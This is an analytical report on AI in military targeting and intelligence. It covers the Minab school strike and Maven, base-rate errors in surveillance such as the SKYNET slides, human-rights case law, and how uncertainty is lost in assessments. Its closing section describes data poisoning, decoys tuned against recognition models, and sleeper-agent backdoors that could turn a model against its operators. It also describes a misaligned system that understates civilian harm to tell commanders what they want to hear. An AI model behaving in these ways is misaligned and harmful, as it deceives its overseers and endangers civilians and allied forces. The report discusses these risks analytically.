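Before a strike, a target goes through what the US military calls the "kill chain", a series of steps that has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the compound in Minab was probably a "deliberate" target, meaning one that planners choose in advance. It would have been on a list that US forces had compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise, and people would have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Yet The New Indian Express (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that confidence in the compound's classification as military stayed high at every stage.

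Additional reviews give more protection against an error only if they can fail independently. Suppose five people each miss 20 percent of wrong targets, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all five miss the same one is 0.2⁵, or about three in 10,000. If all five rely on the same database entry, they will usually miss the same errors, and the chance stays close to 20 percent. If the entry is wrong and they have nothing to compare it with, the chance approaches 100 percent, no matter how many people review it.

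CNN's sources give a more critical account, in which some of those involved had reason to doubt the record. Three people familiar with the decisions said the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that doing so contributed directly to the strike on the school, SAN reports.

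Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed ones largely unverified, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which also relays CNN's reporting. Updating mobile sites first makes sense because a missile launcher's old location is useless once it has moved. But a building's use can change even though its location doesn't, so a missile can hit the planned coordinates precisely and kill people whom the record doesn't mention.

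The reports from Bloomberg and CNN are hard to reconcile fully. People who had seen a warning about old information should not have been so confident in the classification. Perhaps only senior commanders saw the warnings, or perhaps too many records carried one for it to be useful. If 600 of 1,000 targets have the same warning, a hurried commander can't use it to find the school.

The US military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command carried out the vetting.

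### What Maven contributed

In a March report for Semafor, Albergotti blamed people, citing former military officials and others who knew parts of the campaign. They said that analysts had missed both the changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to put it in the database. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people can. They added that the military's AI mostly helped identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones already on a list. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge, likewise told Military Times that the AI was not the main problem.

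The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September agreed that the record was out of date but added that some of Central Command's staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. The site was misclassified when it entered Maven, which then listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. It is not clear why some staff also expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

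Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They also said that users often come to expect things from such tools that aren't in the contract.

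These accounts differ partly because they explain different things. Albergotti's sources explain how people put the error into the record and left it there, while Bloomberg's explain why nobody caught it later. Albergotti himself describes a check that could have exposed the error, in which software compares satellite images pixel by pixel for changes. But reviewers would normally ask for it only after noticing something odd, so it is of little use against an error that everyone believes.

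Palantir's denial does not rule out overreliance, because software can do everything its contract requires while its users trust it to do something else. Central Command's staff thought Maven was checking the intelligence, but Palantir considered checking it to be the government's job.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg the function had already caught some. If Palantir could build this within months, it could probably have built it before the war, although that doesn't show that anyone had asked for it.

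It is uncertain how much Claude, the language model inside Maven, contributed. The Decoder reports it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times says it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes, while Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. None of these accounts traces the choice of the school to Claude. But a model that drafted a justification from the official record would have repeated the record's mistake in convincing legal language.

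Speed may have been Maven's most important contribution. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and according to The New Indian Express, the collapse of negotiations with Iran had left only days to assess and approve the first day's 1,000 or more targets. The wrong record would still have been in the database without Maven, and a slower campaign might have reached the school a week later, but it might also have given someone time to look at a new photograph. US forces had also hit the wrong building before Maven existed. In 2015 a gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for over an hour and killed 42 people. ProPublica reports that investigators found several human and system errors.

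### The missing civilian-harm review

Staff in the Pentagon's programme to reduce civilian harm might have asked a different question about the target. The Pentagon created the programme, with about 200 staff, after a US missile killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives in Kabul in 2021. The staff were to map where civilians lived and worked before a campaign and update the no-strike list, which names schools, hospitals and other places that US forces may not attack. ProPublica notes that it is not known whether the school was on that list.

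Under Defense Secretary Hegseth, the Pentagon cut around 90 percent of this programme. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, a figure its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has confirmed. ProPublica reports that "a handful" of the posts were refilled for the Iran campaign. The programme's central office went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

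Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg attributed this to the cuts and to a decision not to involve the team in planning. Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine. One person could not have replaced ten. If each check took ten minutes, one reviewer would need about 167 hours to check 1,000 targets, or roughly a week without sleep, while ten reviewers would need about 17 hours each.

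Former staff believe the programme could have made a difference in Iran, but they have an obvious interest in saying so. Bloomberg's report leaves open whether a review would have raised questions about the school. A review by staff who map schools and hospitals would have had a better chance of doing so than another look at the same record, because those staff use other sources, and public maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013. Critics of the programme told ProPublica that the laws of war already protect civilians and that more oversight could make commanders slow to act. The existing procedures did not protect the children in Minab, although that alone does not prove that an extra review would have.

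The Pentagon has meanwhile tried to speed up this work with AI. According to The Intercept, the programme's central office developed an assistant that helps staff analyse where civilians are, and it cut assessment time by 97 percent in an army exercise. Like the published claims for Maven, this figure measures speed rather than accuracy.

### What someone could have predicted at Minab

This kind of failure was foreseeable in detail. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing weaknesses in the target database. In Syria in the mid-2010s, US target data had sometimes been 10 or 20 years old. If CNN's sources are right, the system itself contained warnings about old records in Iran, and analysts knew that they had not yet checked the fixed sites. Anyone who knew this could have expected some buildings on the list to have changed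 use, and could have ordered new images of them.

Central Command could also have estimated what share of its records were wrong. Suppose it had picked 100 fixed sites at random, checked them against new images and found that three were no longer military. That would suggest about 30 wrong records in 1,000, with a plausible range from about 6 to 85. Even the low end would have been a reason to check the whole list before the war or to strike fewer fixed sites on the first day.

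This particular failure was foreseeable only in a narrower sense. The facts about the building were in the analyst's note, on the school's website and on public maps, but there is no evidence that anyone with the power to remove it from the list had seen them. Predicting the strike would not have required knowing how an AI model works. Minab therefore supports Taddeo and colleagues' argument that predictability depends on people and organisations as well as engineering, but it is a poor example of an AI system behaving in ways that nobody could foresee.

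Nobody knows how many similar errors the campaign contained. The Intercept reports that Cooper said in May he was aware of one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions, while Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in Iran. The Pentagon had stopped work on a database for tracking such harm the year before. Until someone investigates those incidents, nobody can tell whether the school was the only target US forces chose from an outdated record.

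## Risks to citizens' rights

When an intelligence agency wrongly flags someone as a suspect, that person may never learn of it. The mistake may also leave no visible evidence, whereas a missile that hits the wrong building leaves wreckage and bereaved families, so journalists can find out about it. The risk to citizens is greatest when agencies use AI to search whole populations, because even a very low error rate can then affect many thousands of people.

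### From a wrong flag to a harm

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson, a community worker in London, walked past police cameras near London Bridge that were comparing people's faces with a watchlist. The software matched him with a picture of his brother, who was on the list. Officers stopped and questioned him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The encounter left him distressed, angry and afraid that it would happen again, according to the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), a summary of the judgment in his later case against the Metropolitan Police.

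The software's mistake was understandable, since brothers often look alike, and it harmed Thompson because officers acted on it. In intelligence work, a mistake can pass between more people. The European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) describes the steps in bulk interception, in which an agency collects large quantities of communications without starting from particular suspects. The agency intercepts and stores the messages, and software searches them using "selectors" such as email addresses. Analysts then read what the search finds, and the agency may put the results in a report and share them with other services, including foreign ones.

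If the search picks out the wrong person, an analyst reads an innocent person's messages. If the analyst also believes the flag, the report may lead to that person being put on a watchlist, and a border officer in another country may detain her without knowing why she was suspected. If the software makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another, that group suffers more of this harm. People who are never flagged may also change their behaviour. Silkie Carlo, who brought the court case with Thompson and directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, says facial recognition at protests risks a "chilling effect" on lawful assembly.

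Thompson could go to court because the police had stopped him in the street. People under secret surveillance usually can't, and the European Court of Human Rights accepts that agencies have to keep surveillance secret while it is under way. It therefore calls for independent checks during that time. Afterwards, it expects either the authorities to notify people or a court to be open to anyone who suspects surveillance, even without proof. But someone who doesn't suspect that an agency flagged her has no reason to apply. If the flag was a mistake, the agency's records also won't show it as one, which makes the system look more accurate than it is.

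### Why most flags are wrong when targets are rare

Suppose an agency searches a population of 50 million that contains 1,000 real targets. Its system finds 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else:

Right flags: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

Wrong flags: 49,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 50,000

Share of flags that are right: 900 / (900 + 50,000) ≈ 1.8 percent

The agency could truthfully say that its system clears 99.9 percent of innocent people, even though about 98 of every 100 people it flags would be innocent. This happens because real targets make up such a small share of the population (a low base rate). For half of the flags to be right, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 56,000. By the 3/n rule for tests with no errors, showing that it met this limit would take about 167,000 independent trials on innocent people without a false alarm.

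Even with good tests, the agency could not predict what share of its flags would be correct, because that also depends on the number of targets, which agencies seldom know. If there were 100 targets instead of 1,000, the same system would flag 90 of them and the same 50,000 innocent people, and the share of correct flags would fall to about 0.2 percent.

Human review helps, but it requires analysts to look into the lives of all 50,000 innocent people flagged. If checking a flag takes ten minutes, checking them all would take about 8,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for five analysts. If the analysts cleared 80 percent of the wrong flags and kept all the right ones, 900 targets and 10,000 innocent people would remain flagged. About one in 12 of the remaining flags would be right, a much higher share than before the review.

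A second test can work better than a reviewer if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Such a test, with the same error rates as the first, would leave 810 targets and only about 50 innocent people flagged. However, different tests often make related errors about people. A test of where phones go would flag the aid workers next to the militia's warehouse, and a test of whom they call probably would too.

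An agency could reply that a flag is only a lead. A list on which one name in 57 is a target is much better than picking people at random from this population, which would find a target once in 50,000 tries. That is a good reason to use the list to decide where to look next, provided that looking is not very intrusive, but it does not justify detaining the people on the list or sending their names to a foreign service without explaining how few are likely to be targets.

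### The SKYNET slides

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried a search of this kind on mobile phones in Pakistan. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a presentation leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, describes an attempt to find couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. The researchers searched about 55 million phone identifiers for any that "behave similarly" to those of known couriers, for example by travelling unusually often. They deliberately did not trace who had called whom. An innocent person could therefore come under suspicion without having contacted a suspect.

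The NSA researchers had seven known couriers. They trained the model on six, hid the seventh among ordinary phones and checked whether the model could find it, then repeated this for each courier. Their first detector looked for phones close to the average of the known couriers. When set to miss half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged at least 20 percent of the other phones. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, cut this to 0.18 percent at the same setting. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that this rate would produce about 99,000 false hits among 55 million records.

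The researchers then added training examples by searching internal reports for the word "courier", and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent. At that rate, the model would wrongly flag 4,400 of 55 million phones. A figure of 15,000 that appeared in the press applies the rate to Pakistan's whole population instead of to the phones in the search. If there were 1,000 couriers and the model found half of them, about 10 percent of its flags would be right. That is a higher share than in the hypothetical agency's search, but the model would miss the other 500 couriers.

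Even 4,400 is a rough estimate. The false-alarm rate of 0.008 percent appears to come from a test on 100,000 phones, which would mean eight false alarms. Because that number is so small, the plausible range for the full search is about 1,900 to 8,700. The miss rate is even less certain because it is based on only seven couriers, so one more or fewer miss changes it by 14 percentage points. The researchers also assumed that every randomly chosen phone belonged to someone innocent. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* quotes the data scientist Patrick Ball, who called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the algorithm.

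The slides label Ahmed Zaidan, a reporter for Al Jazeera, as a member of a terrorist group on the basis of his travel to Peshawar and Lahore. A reporter who goes to meet militants may well move around the country as a courier does. Zaidan correctly matched the pattern the NSA was looking for, but being labelled a terrorist could put him in serious danger. Taddeo and colleagues describe this kind of result as formally correct but unwanted. It was also easy to foresee, since journalists were known to interview al-Qaeda's leaders.

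How the NSA used the results is disputed. A headline from the technology site Ars Technica, repeated by Privacy International, suggests that the program may have led to thousands of deaths in drone strikes. But the slides call the findings preliminary, say that "much remains" to be done, and don't show that anyone used the model's output to choose whom to kill. The NSA would also have had reason to keep couriers alive, because following them could lead it to the leaders they served. The slides do show that the NSA scored tens of millions of phones by their users' movements. Nearly all of those users were of no interest to it, whether the scores led to strikes or only to closer surveillance.

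### The legal argument

Taddeo and colleagues recommend that impact assessments for human-machine teams take account of the predictability problem and its potential effect on human rights. In Europe, there is also a legal argument for doing so:

1. A state may interfere with people's private lives only under a law whose effects they can foresee.
2. The interference must also be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.
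3. Officials have to judge proportionality before they interfere.
4. To do that, they need an estimate of what the team will do, including how many people it will wrongly flag.
5. If nobody can make such an estimate, nobody can properly judge whether the interference is proportionate.

The first two premises are settled law under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. British practice at the time of the *Big Brother Watch* case illustrates the third. Before issuing a bulk warrant, a minister had to be satisfied that it was proportionate, which included asking whether less intrusive means could reasonably have obtained the information.

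The fourth premise is the contested one. *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020), a Royal United Services Institute study commissioned by the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, sets out the UK Supreme Court's test of proportionality. Under this test, the aim must be important enough to limit a right, the measure must be rationally connected to that aim, there must be no less intrusive measure that would do, and the result must strike a fair balance between the individual and the community. It is hard to see how an official could assess that balance without knowing whether a search is likely to produce 500 wrong flags or 50,000. A search whose flags were no better than chance would also have no rational connection to its aim.

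Officials routinely make decisions under uncertainty, however, and they don't need an exact error rate. A cautious upper limit may be enough, particularly if a wrong flag leads to nothing worse than a second check. The fourth premise is reasonable if it requires a range of error rates and a description of the likely kinds of error, but far too strict if it requires officials to predict whom the system will flag.

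Proportionality can also count in favour of using AI. Babuta and colleagues point out that states have a duty under the Convention to take reasonable measures to protect people from known risks to life, and that agencies could therefore have a duty to adopt better technology. In the example of 50 million people, the system misses 100 targets, some of whom may go on to kill. An agency that refused to use AI until it produced no false alarms would put other people's rights at risk.

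### Two cases on what officials must know

In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may use bulk interception to protect national security. But it ruled unanimously that the British system violated Article 8, according to its *UK surveillance regime* (2021). One reason was that no body independent of the government authorised the warrants. Another was that warrant applications did not mention the categories of selectors that analysts would use, so nobody could assess at the time of authorisation whether those categories were necessary and proportionate.

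This supports part of the fourth premise, because the court objected to officials approving a search without knowing how the agency would choose whose messages to read. A model that selects people by dozens of features of their phone use serves much the same purpose as a list of selectors, so officials would presumably need to know at least what kinds of behaviour it looks for. However, the court did not ask for an error rate. Error rates also matter less for selectors such as email addresses, because a search for an address returns messages that contain it, while a behavioural model can only estimate who resembles a suspect.

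In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered the use of live facial recognition by South Wales Police, who had twice used it in places where the claimant, Edward Bridges, was present. The court found a breach of Article 8 because the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. This finding did not rest on any uncertainty about the software.

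Bridges lost on proportionality. He argued that the judges should consider the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. They replied that the effect on each person in his position was negligible and did not become weightier because it was repeated, and that the balancing exercise is "not a mathematical one". This seems to rule out simply multiplying a small intrusion by 50 million. But the judges were considering people whose faces the system scanned and discarded. Being wrongly flagged and stopped by the police is not a negligible intrusion, so the number of people it happens to should still count.

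Bridges had more success with the equality duty, which requires British public authorities to consider how their policies might affect different groups. The police offered figures from deployments between 2017 and 2018, in which 208 of 290 alerts (72 percent) were false. Alerts were false more often for women (82 percent) than for men (66 percent), though some of the errors involved two women whose faces the software readily confused with others. The officer who compiled the figures saw no sign of ethnic bias because 98.5 percent of the people wrongly flagged were white.

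The judges were not satisfied, because the figures left out everyone who had walked past without setting off an alert. Suppose 9,000 white people and 1,000 Black people pass a camera, and it wrongly flags 90 of the white people and 20 of the Black people. White people make up 82 percent of the false alerts, but a Black passer-by is twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. South Wales Police could not make this comparison because the system immediately deleted the data of anyone it didn't match, to protect their privacy. Testing for bias would therefore need a separate trial with people whose identity and ethnicity the testers knew.

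The manufacturer had refused to release details of its training data because it considered them commercially sensitive. The judges found this understandable but held that the police still had their own duty to find out whether the software was biased. Requiring two people, including a police officer, to agree before anyone acted on a match did not satisfy this duty. The judges noted that people also make mistakes, especially when they identify someone they have never seen before.

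This ruling supports the argument more firmly than the others in these two cases. It requires an authority to make reasonable enquiries about how its software treats different groups before using it, even on a trial basis. It does not require the impossible, and it concerns how a decision is made more than the outcome. It is based on British equality law, so a court elsewhere might rule differently.

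### Foreseeable law and unforeseeable outputs

A government lawyer could object that the argument confuses two meanings of "foreseeable". A law is foreseeable in the legal sense if people can tell from it when and how the state may interfere with their rights, even if no one can predict each decision made under it. In an earlier Supreme Court judgment, which the Court of Appeal quoted in *Bridges*, Lord Sumption wrote that complete codification was impossible and that it is enough for the law to lay down principles that people can predictably apply.

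The European Court of Human Rights takes a similar view of secret surveillance, where foreseeability can't mean that suspects can tell when to expect it and so avoid it. In *Big Brother Watch*, it accepted that the circumstances in which Britain might intercept someone's messages were foreseeable enough, even though senders could not know or control which cables would carry their messages.

The High Court's April 2026 ruling in Thompson and Carlo's case shows how much the two meanings can differ. The Metropolitan Police adopted a policy in September 2024, several months after officers stopped Thompson. It allows live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also sets out who may go on a watchlist and requires a proportionality assessment before every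 deployment. The court held that the policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, and dismissed the claim.

The judges refused to admit expert reports on the technology's reach and effectiveness because these did not help decide whether the policy was lawful. A policy can therefore be foreseeable in law even if nobody has shown how often the software is wrong. Thompson and Carlo did not challenge the policy's proportionality, where such evidence might have mattered more, or bring a claim under the equality duty. Page (2026) writes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The decision was set to go to appeal, according to Starkey (2026) in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, so the courts may still consider these questions.

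The government lawyer is right about the first premise, so an unpredictable AI system does not by itself make the law behind it unforeseeable. But this doesn't affect the other premises. Even when the rules are clear about who may search which data, and for what purpose, the official who authorises a search can't tell from them how many innocent people it will flag.

In *Bridges*, the claimant argued that people might never know that the police cameras had scanned them, and so could not challenge it. The judges replied that the police had used the cameras openly and done all they reasonably could to tell the public. An agency that searches phone records in secret cannot use that defence, so the estimate it makes beforehand has to protect people who will have no chance to object later.

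### Whether a machine intrudes less than a human reader

Agencies can also argue that AI protects privacy, because software can sort through millions of messages without a person reading most of them. Babuta and colleagues found no agreement on this. Some of the people they consulted or cited thought that automation reduces intrusion because analysts see less personal data and choose their targets more precisely. Others thought that collecting, storing and processing the data is intrusive whether or not a person ever reads it. Ronja Kniep, a researcher they quote, suggests that an algorithm that looks for patterns is more intrusive than a simple keyword search.

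In *Big Brother Watch*, the court held that Article 8 applies from the moment of interception, rejecting the British government's argument that the only meaningful interference occurred when someone selected communications for examination. The court did not consider intercepting messages and immediately discarding them a particularly serious intrusion, but it found that the intrusion grows at each later step and that the need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst examines what a particular person has written. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) notes as a drawback of this approach that the court no longer treats access to the data as "a separate and further interference".

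In the court's view, a machine search is less intrusive than human reading but still intrusive, and it matters a great deal whom the machine passes on to analysts. In the example of 50 million people, the software spares 99.9 percent of innocent people from human attention, but an agency with a few dozen analysts could never have examined the other 50,000 without it. AI reduces intrusion if it replaces human reading that would have happened anyway, and increases it if it makes new searches possible. To know which will happen, an agency has to predict both the system's error rate and how much more its staff will search once searching takes less effort.

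British rules cover the collection of data better than its later use. Babuta and colleagues observe that the authorisation process centres on collection, so an agency may later apply a new AI tool to data it obtained lawfully for simpler searches. GCHQ requires its analysts to record why each search of bulk data is necessary and proportionate. But a panel of technical experts that advises the agencies' overseer warned in 2018 that AI would make it harder to know what analysis had been done, and that the resulting intrusion was "not a fixed impact". Several tools used together may also reveal a lot about a person, even if each reveals little on its own.

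Powell, Oswald and Janjeva (2025) found strong overall support among the British public for processing personal data for national security. Their CETaS report, *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing*, combined a citizens' panel with a survey. The survey reached 3,035 adults online in late 2024, with an additional sample of 519 people aged 18 to 24 (Savanta, *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security*, 2025). It found that 79 percent supported collecting and processing personal data to investigate terrorism and serious crime, while 28 percent opposed using such data to train a tool that predicts people's behaviour (Biometric Update, *8 in 10 Brits support biometrics, personal data collection for national security*).

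That second figure matters for systems like SKYNET, which infer what people are from how they behave. Babuta and colleagues were also sceptical of such tools, and thought predicting individuals' behaviour would probably be of limited value for assessing threats. The survey also found that people know little about what the agencies do. Someone can support investigating terrorism without having considered whether finding 900 targets is worth wrongly flagging 50,000 people, so the 79 percent figure does not show that people consent to searches on that scale.

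### Exemptions and overseers

New laws on AI do not apply to most military and intelligence work. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public authority or a private company operates them. A system that the police also use for ordinary law enforcement remains covered. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence. It also allows states not to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities comply with international law, including human rights law.

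These exemptions don't affect states' obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights, so the case law on Article 8 matters a great deal for intelligence agencies. The Convention recognises national security as a legitimate aim, and the court gives states wide discretion over how to protect it, but states must still show that their safeguards work. British agencies also have their own data protection rules, under which certificates can exempt them from some duties but not from the duty to process personal data lawfully and securely.

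In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees how the agencies use these powers. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* reports that the commissioner, Brian Leveson, discussed the challenges of new technology when he chaired a panel on the CETaS survey in 2025. The article argues for oversight because AI could allow investigations to cover far more people than was previously possible.

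Overseers have so far looked mainly at the reasons analysts give for a search. In 2016 the commissioner responsible for interception "was impressed by the quality of the statements" that analysts wrote to justify new selectors, and the review of GCHQ's searches in 2018 was also favourable. Such checks can catch an analyst who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity. But a search with an excellent written justification can still produce a list on which 98 percent of the people are innocent. To discover that, an overseer would have to sample the people a system had flagged and check how many turned out to be targets.

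## Risks to security

Wrong flags also harm the state whose software produces them, because analysts checking 50,000 innocent people have less time for the 900 real targets. The harm can be much greater when a team's output reaches the people who decide whether to threaten or use force. An unpredictable team can misinform them by mistake, pass on an enemy's deception, or recommend steps that make a crisis worse.

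### How uncertainty gets lost on the way to a minister

British intelligence analysts learn to express uncertainty with standard phrases for probability and a statement of how confident they are in the evidence. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, examined how well this system works for findings that come partly from AI. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for senior decision-makers, commissioned the study from CETaS. Over seven months, the researchers interviewed 30 analysts and other officials, some of them in groups. They then ran an exercise on election security in which 16 senior officials made decisions based on invented but technically plausible results from a classification program.

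Hughes and colleagues describe a process that removes technical detail at each stage. The analyst starts with several facts about a model, such as its error rates and the origin of its training data. She reduces these to the model's accuracy and its past consistency, then combines those two into a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating helps her choose the wording of the assessment, which is normally all the minister sees. The researchers favour this simplification because ministers have little time and vary greatly in how well they understand the technology. They cite evidence to the Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, struggled with key terms and statistics.

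A single rating can hide differences that matter, though. Suppose two programs look for fake videos made by a foreign state. When program A flags a video, it is right 90 percent of the time (its precision), but it finds only half of all the fakes (its recall). Program B finds 90 percent of the fakes, but only half of its flags are right. Engineers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score:

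F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both programs score 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4, or about 0.64. Program A is much safer for a minister who wants to accuse a foreign government over a particular video, but program B would miss less if she wants to know how large the campaign is. If the assessment gives only an overall level of confidence, she can't tell which of these purposes the evidence suits.

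The rating may also be too high. Hughes and colleagues warn that errors can build up when one model works on another's output. Suppose one program transcribes a recording, another translates the transcript and a third searches the translation for threats. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 73 percent of the time (0.9³). An analyst who knows only the last program's accuracy would report 90 percent. Old test results can also mislead her. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91 percent of cases.

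The officials in the exercise scrutinised the AI's findings much more than they would have other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models whose results nobody could interpret. They generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They saw its findings as a good reason to investigate, but not as enough on their own to justify high-stakes action. One participant admitted knowing "so little about AI" that they did not feel confident enough to decide. Officials with technical expertise led the conversation, which left the others out of parts of it.

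The officials' caution is reassuring, but it may not carry over to real decisions, because they knew that researchers were watching them and that the findings came from AI. A finished assessment may say so little about AI's role that a minister doesn't know a judgement depends on a model and has no reason to ask about the model. Most of the people consulted thought an assessment usually needed to say no more than that analysts had used AI, and Hughes and colleagues add that even this could be a distraction when AI's part was minor.

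Officials also trusted an AI finding more when sources they could interpret supported it. This is sensible if those sources are independent of the software. But if a program picked 200 intercepts out of 100,000 for an analyst to read, they will tend to support whatever the program was searching for. Hughes and colleagues compare this to searching the same haystack repeatedly and ignoring the rest of the field. They add that a biased model can influence what an agency collects next, and then report higher confidence because the new data have the same bias.

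The study makes six recommendations:

1. The government's head of the intelligence assessment profession should set standard terms for AI's limitations and a threshold for telling decision-makers that analysts used it.
2. Assessments should stay readable for people without technical knowledge, with details of the system's performance available on request.
3. The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy should find out what training analysts need.
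4. Decision-makers and their staff should receive basic training in AI.
5. Experts should offer short briefings before high-stakes meetings that depend on AI.
6. A formal programme should accredit AI systems for intelligence work.

The second recommendation is the best remedy for the lost detail because it keeps the original figures available. Its weakness is that someone has to ask for them, and the exercise suggests that the officials who understand least may also be the least likely to speak up. Accreditation would help both the analyst and the minister, although it would cover the model but not the analyst's checks. In 2024 the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for such systems. The NGA has since begun accrediting its own image-recognition models.

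### Why a bad assessment can go unnoticed

A wrong assessment, unlike a strike on the wrong building, may never come to light. Suppose analysts warn that a neighbouring state will probably attack, and the government sends troops to the border. If no attack follows, the troops may have deterred it or the warning may have been wrong. Even if the government does nothing, a peaceful month doesn't refute an assessment that called an attack likely, because likely events sometimes don't happen.

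An agency can check the accuracy of its confidence ratings only across groups of judgements. Suppose its analysts give 80 percent confidence to judgements that are right 60 percent of the time. In a set of ten, they would typically get six right instead of eight. But analysts whose 80 percent ratings were accurate would also get six or fewer right about 12 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence of overconfidence. With 50 judgements, 30 correct answers instead of 40 would be strong evidence. To collect 50, however, the agency needs questions with clear answers and a model that stays the same long enough to answer them all.

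Britain's assessments of Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion contained errors of this kind, although no AI was involved. According to Hughes and colleagues, the official review led by Lord Butler found that several key judgements did not properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. Those errors came to light because an army occupied Iraq and inspectors could search it, which seldom happens. An AI-assisted assessment would be even harder to review. Investigators would need to know which version of the model the analyst used and what she asked it, and the model might answer differently when they repeated the question.

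### When an adversary can predict the team better

The errors discussed so far happened without anyone trying to cause them. An adversary can also look for such errors, and one who has studied a team's weaknesses may predict quite well the failures that surprise the organization that runs it.

Suppose a recognition program mistakes 2 percent of harmless objects for missile launchers, and its owner doesn't know which ones. An enemy obtains a copy and tests 200 designs for a cheap decoy on it. If each design independently has a 2 percent chance of fooling the program, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98 percent (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). The enemy can then build hundreds of decoys to that design. The 2 percent error rate still holds for ordinary objects, but the program will mistake nearly every decoy for a launcher.

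Classified software is hard to obtain, but language models are easier to study because the companies that supply the Pentagon also sell models to the public. A trick that works on the public version may fail on a military version, which may have different instructions and safeguards. But an enemy can try thousands of tricks at little cost.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a think-tank memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), describes three ways an adversary could attack these systems. The adversary could poison a model's training data so that the model learns subtly wrong behaviour. It could feed the system misleading inputs, such as false sensor readings, during an operation. Or it could tamper with a model to create a "sleeper agent", which behaves normally until a particular trigger appears and then acts against its operators, for example by selecting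 allied forces as targets.

Ordinary testing provides little protection against a sleeper agent, because testers learn nothing about the trigger from trials that do not contain it, however many they run. The person who planted the trigger can predict the model's response to it, which the model's owner has never seen. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including tests in which specialists try to provoke it.

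The memo also covers misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its operators want without anyone having tampered with it. Developers may accidentally reward the wrong objective, teaching a system to prioritize easily confirmed, low-value targets over important ones. A system may also apply a goal badly outside its training conditions. For instance, one that learned to prefer decisions consistent with existing doctrine may do poorly against irregular fighters. A system may also tell commanders what they want to hear by understating the expected harm to civilians. An enemy who discovered any of these tendencies could exploit it, perhaps by displaying easily confirmed, low-value targets to divert attention from important ones.

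People and institutions also create openings for deception. Besides automation bias, Rosen and Anderson-Samways list confirmation bias, in which people accept output because it fits their expectations. A deceiver who knows what a headquarters expects can stage evidence to match. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn of "cognitive offloading", in which staff leave more and more of the reasoning to the system, and of deskilling, in which they gradually lose the ability to make the assessment themselves. Staff with less practice at reading raw intelligence would be less likely to notice that some of it was staged.

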